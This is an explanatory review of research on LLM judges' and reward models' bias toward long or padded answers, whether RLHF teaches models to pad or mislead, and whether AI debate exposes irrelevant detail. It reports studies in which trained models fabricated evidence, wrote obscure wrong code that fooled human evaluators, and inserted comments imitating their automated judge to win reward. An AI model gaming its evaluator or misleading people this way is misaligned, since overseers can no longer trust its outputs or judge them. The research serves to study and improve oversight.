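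Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that vision-language models judging answers about images favoured whichever answer looked more informative, even when it was wrong. The measured bias exceeded 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 50% for the other models. Making the answers equally long reduced the bias but did not remove it, so length explains only part of it. For Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, the bias fell from 52.9% to 40.2% on one benchmark and from 55.4% to 39.1% on another. The result does not isolate the effect of irrelevant detail, because an informative-looking wrong answer may contain false claims that would support it if they were true.

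### Longer answers without new facts

Soumik measured automated judges' preference for length with 50 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each question and then expanded it without adding new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so it ranges from −1 to +1.

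Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version, scoring −0.12, but the difference is only six pairs out of 50 and could be chance. All five are older models, and their successors may behave differently.

The five judges could tell when extra length was useful. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, each judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The three that favoured expanded answers therefore failed to discount length that added nothing.

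In 16 of the 50 expanded pairs, however, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the results show a preference for longer text, which was not always the padded version. The added words also elaborated on the original, and a judge might react differently to new but irrelevant facts.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for longer summaries in more natural material. Four language models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although winners and losers differed in length by only 13 or 14 words on average.

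Zarei and colleagues then limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. A program counted the words and sent each summary back for revision until it met the limit. The average difference in length shrank to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the original preference for longer summaries may have been reasonable, because a longer summary can include more of the article. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show how often the longer summary deserved to win.

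*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models judging spoken answers also had a significant bias toward verbose ones, though they remained reliable when the recordings were noisy.

### Length bias in reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer is used.

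All five reward models showed a length bias, but not in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but chose the correct answer much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models were more likely to prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

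Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias without retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, or vector, and calculates the score from it. They took the average vector for wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, that represents wordiness. They then adjusted each answer's vector, h, before the model scored it:

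h′ = h − (p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the vector extends in the direction of wordiness. Subtracting the component in that direction leaves the perpendicular components unchanged, and the score can no longer depend on the component that was removed.

On a separate benchmark, the adjustment reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected if the adjustment was undoing a penalty on long answers. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the adjustment raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

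These results are encouraging for length but are weaker evidence about irrelevance. Fein and colleagues lengthened only correct answers, so the mathematics test does not measure how often a wordy wrong answer would beat a right one. The adjustment also can't distinguish padding from a necessary step in a long proof, and it would do little about an answer that replaced useful sentences with irrelevant ones of the same length.

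Adjusting for irrelevance in the same way might be harder. The method failed to correct reward models' preference for answers that agreed with the user, because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with correct ones. A sentence's relevance likewise depends on the question and the answer, so a single direction may not capture it.

### Instructions to the judge

Changing the judge's instructions is easier than altering a model. Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the prompt on ten judges, using persuasive explanations.

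| Instruction added | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation and no instruction | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
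| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Telling judges to be conservative worked best on average, but it recovered less than half of the lost rejections. It also made judges reject more right answers, as one would expect from a stricter threshold. Most of the gain came from two small Gemma models, whose rejection rates for wrong answers each rose by about 22 points. The other eight judges gained only about two points on average, and two of them got slightly worse.

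Warnings about bias or persuasion had almost no effect on average, much like Kemmelmeier's instruction to separate relevant from irrelevant facts. Summarising the explanation had no average effect because its effects on individual judges cancelled out. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rejection rate for wrong answers from 15.7% to 31.1% but lowered Gemma 3-12B's from 25.8% to 15.8%.

More elaborate prompts can improve a judge while increasing its preference for length. Soumik asked judges to analyse both answers step by step before choosing. On a benchmark where the worse answer is superficially attractive, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the correct verdict from 74% to 87%. But on the expanded pairs, Claude's length score rose from −0.12 to +0.06, and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.26. A combined prompt, which added separate criterion scores and a second reading in reverse order, raised Llama's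 length score from +0.44 to +0.56 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.40 to +0.32. None of Soumik's methods reduced the preference for length in every judge.

Zarei and colleagues had more success reducing a different bias, in which judges often changed their verdict when the two summaries swapped places. Letting judges call a pair equal and having them analyse each summary before comparing the two reduced this inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But to reduce the advantage of longer summaries, the researchers had to change the summaries themselves.

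## Whether training teaches models to pad

Evaluators often accept an answer more readily when more text supports it, but this makes models pad more only if training teaches them to. Discussions often merge three claims: that training makes answers longer, that it makes wrong answers more convincing, and that it teaches models to add irrelevant detail because the detail misleads evaluators. Each claim needs its own support, because a model could become wordier without misleading anyone, or more misleading by inventing relevant evidence.

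### From a preference to a habit

RLHF could teach padding in four steps, and each needs different evidence.

1. Raters favour padded answers. Researchers can test this with pairs of equally long answers that differ only in relevance.
2. The reward model learns the preference. It should then give the padded answers in such pairs higher scores.
3. Optimisation amplifies the preference. Researchers would need to count irrelevant sentences before and after training, and compare the result with a run whose reward does not favour them.
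4. The effect carries over to people. Evaluators should accept more wrong answers from the trained model, and fewer again once someone deletes the padding.

Optimisation can turn a slight preference into a very strong habit. Developers usually train a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If λ is the strength of the penalty, and two versions of an answer differ only in padding, the ideal solution is

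odds of padding after training = odds before × e^(extra reward ÷ λ)

In the earlier example, padding raised the reward by about 0.4 because raters preferred it 60% of the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) set λ to 0.04 in the main experiments of *A Long Way to Go*. At that value, the odds of padding would rise by a factor of about 25,000, so a model that began by padding one answer in ten would end up padding nearly all of them. If the penalty were three times as strong, the factor would be about 29 and the model would pad 77% of its answers. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal solution.

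### Length as the test case

Researchers know far more about length than about irrelevance, because a program can count words. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences and measured length at each stage in tokens (words and word fragments).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes on technical answers | Generated automatically |
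| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward model score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 to 230 | 203 to 257 | 59 to 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row was calculated by grouping answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, answers of the same length earned hardly any more reward after training than before, so nearly all of the improvement came from longer answers.

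The WebGPT raters only mildly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most pairs of answers. The models became confident mostly on pairs where raters preferred the longer answer, and in most of their confident mistakes they scored the longer answer higher when raters had chosen the shorter one.

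Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Automated judges compared the results with answers from the starting model. Models trained this way won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while models trained with ordinary RLHF won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges may have favoured longer answers, so these figures don't show that longer answers were better.

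But the length-trained models had learned something besides length. The longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the starting model discouraged repetition, so adding description became the easiest way to write a longer answer. They did not measure whether the added description was useful or irrelevant.

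Training does not always make answers longer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the trained model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and beat ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. Balancing the RLCD data, however, barely reduced the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Developers have since worked to reduce this bias, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models are biased toward shorter answers instead.

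### How much models write when little is needed

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Sixty are empty or unclear messages, 126 are simple factual questions, and 118 ask for a single line of code. The researchers wrote the shortest adequate reply to each and counted how many more characters each of 76 models used. They took each model's median excess for each type of prompt and averaged the three. The table shows a selection of the results.

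| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The sample has no models from after 2025. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to write slightly more, but release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21). GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, wrote the least. These differences suggest that the details of training matter more than whether a developer uses RLHF.

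YapBench measures unnecessary length, only some of which is irrelevant detail. When asked for the largest planet, DeepSeek V3.2 answered Jupiter and gave its diameter, which helps support the answer, but it also described the Great Red Spot, which is irrelevant. When sent only "42", Gemini 3 Flash gave facts about molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson, although there was no question for them to help answer.

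Unneeded detail can also count against a correct answer. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, then added that Pluto has a larger diameter than Mercury. The diameters in its own reply show the opposite. A reader who noticed the mistake might doubt the correct answer too.

The benchmark cannot show whether padding hides errors, because its questions are so easy that models seldom get them wrong. Borisov and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which wordy answers were often less accurate and tended to occur when the model was uncertain. Padding does the most harm when it appears mainly in weak answers. But a model could write more when uncertain because it is hedging, even if raters never rewarded it for doing so.

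### Wrong answers that convince people

The best-known evidence that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, who knew the correct answers, had people evaluate pre- and post-RLHF answers on two tasks.

For the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had three minutes per question. For the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators saw 250 questions per task, didn't know which model had written each output, and earned more for correct judgments.

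Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the reading task using two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments on the same task. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two chatbots' answers.

For programming, the researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

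| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. Less effort does not explain the higher error rates, since evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests.

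The figures also allow a rough check on whether evaluators became more lenient or worse at telling right from wrong. If a share p of outputs is correct and evaluators accept a share H of the correct ones, then

approval rate − error rate = p(2H − 1)

About half of the reading answers were correct. If that share did not change, evaluators' acceptance rate for correct answers fell by roughly ten percentage points after training with the task-specific reward and rose by two after training with the Chatbot Arena reward. Their acceptance rate for correct programs stayed about the same. Nearly all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong outputs, which means evaluators became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. By contrast, longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment mainly made people more lenient.

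Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people evaluate their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, the correctness reward did not depend on the models' arguments, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. The comparison suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

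### What those models learned

The trained reading model did not, on the whole, learn to pad. Both versions invented evidence, but Wen and colleagues report that what the untrained model invented was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer. The trained model was better at making its answer seem supported, both with invented evidence and with real fragments of the passage. It also argued more consistently. In one case, the untrained model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and the evaluator noticed.

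These changes made the arguments look more relevant. A fabricated quotation is false evidence, so deleting irrelevant sentences would not help evaluators catch it.

One published example is harder to classify because its evidence was both false and largely irrelevant. Asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the model wrongly answered that this would give publishers more money. After training, it supported the answer with invented statistics about how much open access would add to the British, American and Australian economies. An evaluator wrote that the statistics indicated the answer was correct, but even genuine figures for national economies would be weak evidence about publishers' income. Wen and colleagues chose the example to illustrate fabrication and did not count how often irrelevant evidence appeared.

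The programming model learned something closer to the opposite of padding. After training, its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching, so evaluators found them harder to follow and relied on running tests. The programs often passed every test the evaluators ran but failed many of the official ones. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%, but evaluators caught the mistake only in the untrained model's clearer code.

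### The missing passages

The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, but Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 at a time, so the model could not have read a typical passage whole. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published as an ICLR 2026 blog post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that it cut the passages to only about 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened versions.

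The reward models scored a question, two possible answers and an argument without seeing the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Training this way could do little to make the model more accurate, but it rewarded the model for becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

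They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. Both the model and the reward model received the full passage, and the model had to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original study it had stayed near 50%.

In their critique, they attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text, but their own results do not support that. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The full passages were clearly important for learning the task, but the change of model or prompts must also have affected the results.

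The experiment shows that RLHF can improve accuracy when the model has the information it needs. But the human evaluation was not repeated, so the experiment leaves open whether the remaining wrong answers would mislead people more than before. A model that gets 72% of questions right may still have become better at defending its wrong answers to the other 28%.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design, because real raters also lack the time to check long documents. They said they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that weak supervision can produce misleading models, but a less convincing defence of calling the training standard, since the paper did not mention the cuts. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and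 doubt only how far this study shows it happening in ordinary RLHF.

The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have favoured dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. If the model rewarded for true correctness worked under the same limits, those limits cannot fully explain the result, because evaluators' confidence was better calibrated when they judged that model's programs.

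### Training against an automated judge

A newer experiment at Google DeepMind avoids some of these problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The reward came from a weaker automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge saw the whole question and could try to solve it. On its own, it solved about two thirds of the problems correctly.

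As training went on, the reward kept rising while accuracy began to fall, and the judge's verdicts became less related to whether the answers were correct. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct final answers. The judge also checked less thoroughly, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The trained model had learned to use authoritative language, skip steps, declare problems flawed and insert comments that imitated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Because the comments appeared in nearly every solution, right or wrong, their likelihood ratio was close to 1, and in that sense the model had learned to add irrelevant material.

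But a fake verdict is very different from a true fact about Mercury's orbit, and a human evaluator would probably notice the fake verdict. Kenton and colleagues found that these behaviours occurred alongside high rewards for wrong answers. They do not report having the judge rescore the same solutions without the comments, which would show how much of the reward was due to the comments.

Two of their preliminary findings are relevant to padding more generally. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions at once, as raters in RLHF usually do, than when it judged them one at a time. The researchers also trained the model to criticise solutions. Without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and won almost every time. They attribute this to the judge's preference for verbose text, although some of the added criticism may have been relevant.

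### Habits that begin before preference training

Models may also learn to pad before anyone rates their answers. Developers first train a model to imitate example answers, and if the examples contain asides, the model will learn to write them too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses a method that could show how much each stage contributes, though it studies citations rather than irrelevant detail. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, saved at successive stages of training.

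| Stage of training | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of these stages | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| After training on preferences | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Final model | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.31 |

Imitation increased the number of citations per answer more than preference training did, although preference training still raised it by half or more. On questions about obscure publications, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 4.8% to 56.7% over the whole training process. Most of that increase came during imitation, before preference training.

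The trained models fabricated considerably more when asked for citations than when asked for an answer of similar length, so this false evidence was not just a by-product of longer answers. Naboulsi concludes that rewards for looking well sourced may have caused the fabrication, but that this is unproven because the study did not vary the reward and the models may simply have been following instructions. The same doubt would apply to a study that found more irrelevant detail in trained models' answers than in untrained models' answers.

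### How strong the evidence is for each claim

There is strong evidence that training can make answers longer. Singhal and colleagues traced the effect from preferences to reward models to finished answers, and could produce it by rewarding length alone. The size of the effect in any current model depends on what its developer did to counter it.

There is moderate evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people. Wen and colleagues measured this directly, and their comparison run suggests that the reward caused it, but the conditions of their reading task probably exaggerated the effect. The evidence that training has this effect on automated judges is stronger, since Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern with a more capable model and a judge that had the information it needed.

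The evidence that models learn irrelevant detail because it misleads evaluators is weak. None of these experiments counted irrelevant statements before and after training, and the reading model in Wen and colleagues' study seems to have become more relevant on the surface. The impersonated verdicts come closer to showing this, but readers would notice that kind of detail in an explanation. Models trained on rubrics are the clearest case of models learning to add material that nobody requested, but this does not prove that the material was irrelevant or that it misled anyone.

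Even a clear rise in irrelevant detail could have several causes. Raters might enjoy an aside about the Great Red Spot without being more likely to believe the answer, or the model might have learned to add such details from its example answers. To remove the padding, a developer would have to change the preference data in the first case and the example answers in the second.

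## Whether debate exposes irrelevant detail

In a debate, a second AI system supplies objections that an evaluator working alone might not think of. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two systems see the same question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning.

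The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irrelevant detail should be even easier to counter, because the opponent only has to point out that the detail makes no difference, not prove it false. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is whichever system "said the most useful true thing". A judge who followed this instruction would give no credit for a fact that is true but useless.

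Suppose one system answers that Mercury is the hottest planet. It argues that Mercury is closest to the Sun, circles it every 88 days, has no moons and had a spacecraft in orbit for four years. Its opponent answers Venus, and replies that the length of Mercury's orbit, its lack of moons and the spacecraft are irrelevant, and that closeness to the Sun does not settle the question because Venus has a thick atmosphere that traps heat. More facts about Mercury's orbit would not rebut this, so the first system objects that the clouds of Venus reflect most of the sunlight that reaches them. The opponent answers that landers have measured about 465 °C on the surface of Venus, which is hotter than Mercury at midday. The judge can now check that one temperature instead of four facts about Mercury.

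Irving and colleagues expect good debates to narrow as they proceed. The full case for an answer is a branching tree of points and replies, too large to show to a person. A debate follows a single branch of that tree, and a system that switches to a new argument partway through should lose.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels, which the two sides took turns revealing. One side had to argue for a wrong digit, but neither side could fake a pixel. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, while the honest side won 88.9% of the debates. When the dishonest side did not have to commit to one digit in advance, the honest side won only 74.4%. The experiment is closer to a test of selective evidence than of irrelevance, because well-chosen pixels can make a 5 look like an 8.

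### The cost of answering irrelevant points

A debater can also use side points to waste an opponent's words. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a similar tactic, in which a dishonest debater stalls with plausible arguments that take a long time to rebut, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. Suppose each turn has a limit of 100 words, and a debater fills one turn with ten side points of ten words each. If the opponent needs 20 words to explain why each point is irrelevant, the reply fills two turns, with no room left to point out the real flaw in the debater's argument.

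The opponent can instead dismiss all ten points in one sentence. This works if the judge can see that the dismissal is right, as most people could with Mercury's moons. On an unfamiliar subject, the judge can't check which system is right, and a blanket dismissal may look like evasion.

Whether padding helps a debater also depends on how the judge treats unanswered points. Human debating competitions penalise a team that fails to answer an argument, which encourages teams to make many. The instructions for AI judges in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) also require them to note and address "dropped arguments". Irving and colleagues propose the opposite rule, that refuting one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, however many others the opponent makes. Under that rule, every extra claim gives the other side another chance to win. But a true, irrelevant statement,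 such as one about Mercury's orbit, adds little risk, since the opponent can call it irrelevant but cannot refute it. Irving and colleagues also worry that a judge may go on believing a side's most convincing point after the opponent has shown that another of that side's points was misleading.

When a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, one failed point should not decide the debate. For these cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. A similar rule for relevance might discourage padding. A system that had to state how strongly the 88-day orbit supports its answer would have to admit that the orbit gives no support, or make a false claim that the opponent could refute.

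In theory, a judge can decide a long debate quickly. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation with m steps, the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Doubling the length with irrelevant steps would add only one bit. But this assumes that the opponent can find the error and that the judge ignores everything else. People usually read the whole debate, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a debate could grow too long for a person to follow. It proposes that the systems resolve their disagreement together, using methods from human mediation.

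Both sides may also pad their arguments with irrelevant detail. If judges average the evidence, padding would dilute the better case, so training should favor keeping that case short. However, if judges like detail, training could teach both systems to add it.

### Word limits and verified quotations

Experimenters often limit the length of debate speeches. Kenton and colleagues, whose critic won almost every debate when it could write as much as it liked, limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. Training went about equally well with all three limits. But a critic sometimes needs more words to explain a subtle mistake.

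The critic's instructions also discouraged irrelevant detail by telling it to find the single error that made the final answer wrong, leave out minor issues and then stop. It was also told to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end of training it rarely confirmed one. Many of its objections correctly identified skipped steps. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes.

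The system writing the solutions had no word limit, so its behaviour is more informative about padding. Without a critic, it had learned to fill its solutions with comments imitating the judge. Kenton and colleagues did not see these comments late in training with a critic, although the system still took shortcuts. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, about two points higher than without one, and stayed near that level instead of falling. The absence of the comments may be the best evidence that debate discourages one kind of irrelevant material. But that finding comes from a partly automated reading of the solutions, and it concerns fake verdicts, not true but irrelevant facts.

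In other experiments, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that the debaters can support their claims with certified quotations, which the judge knows are genuine. This prevents debaters from inventing quotations like those in Wen and colleagues' reading task, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant. For example, a debater could quote a description of the weather alongside any answer. The prompts for AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also limited the length of each turn and the amount of quotation.

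Most trials of debate limit the length of each turn, which makes them a weak test of whether debate exposes padding. A system with 100 words per turn has little room for anything except its main argument. If the judge does well, that may be because the limit kept padding out, rather than because the opponent pointed it out.

### Trials with human judges

The earliest trials had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported that debate beat consultancy when the judge could not see the story. In consultancy, which researchers use as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, a single system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can usually question the system. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger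 language models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrank when judges could read it too. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters finding useful passages rather than exposing bad arguments.

More recent trials use questions on which many people start with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides in a debate, or one randomly chosen side in a consultancy. It could cite reference sources, and the judges could question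 it over three rounds. The judges gave an answer before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each of their 507 participants judged only one case, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The table shows how often people chose the correct answer in the two trials.

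| Trial and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy in Rahman and colleagues' trial because the gains when the consultant was right largely offset the losses when it was wrong. Their detailed results imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, up from 39% beforehand for the wrong consultants. In debates, the share of judges with the wrong answer fell from 37% to 30%. A system arguing alone could often get a false claim accepted, and an opponent largely prevented this.

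The benefit was larger among people who accepted the scientific consensus, whose accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance. Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

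The improvement in Carro and colleagues' debate group was larger but harder to interpret. Of the group's 92 answers, 38 were correct before the debate and 53 afterwards. The group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so accuracy could have risen partly because people gave up a mistaken belief and then guessed. The final score is not reliably better than guessing. Combining the answers of several judges, weighted by their confidence, gave a more convincing result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

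In both trials, the debaters disputed relevant evidence. The results show that an opponent can protect people from a one-sided case, but neither trial varied how much irrelevant detail the case contained.

### What the judge does with an objection

An objection can help only if the judge acts on it. Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of AI models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all of which a program could mark. The stronger model in each pair wrote an answer and argued for it. It also played a critic that could agree or disagree. The weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison without a critic, the judge saw only the answer and the arguments for it. Unlike the consultants in the human trials, the stronger model always defended an answer it had written.

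The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score. This score averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, each measured from 0 to 100.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
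| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that improved, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. The critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections. For instance, if the critic named an input that would break a program, the judge could work through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked the answers much less often after a critic had commented, and instead summarised the critic's disagreement.

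The same probably applies to irrelevant detail. If one side objects that Mercury's orbit is irrelevant, the judge can check by removing the orbit and asking whether the case for Mercury is any weaker. A judge who only notes the disagreement gains nothing from it and has more text to read.

Five pairs are too few to establish why debate helped some judges and not others. In the paper, the judge's ability alone did not predict which pairs improved. But a later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and attributes the difference to whether the judge is above a certain level of ability.

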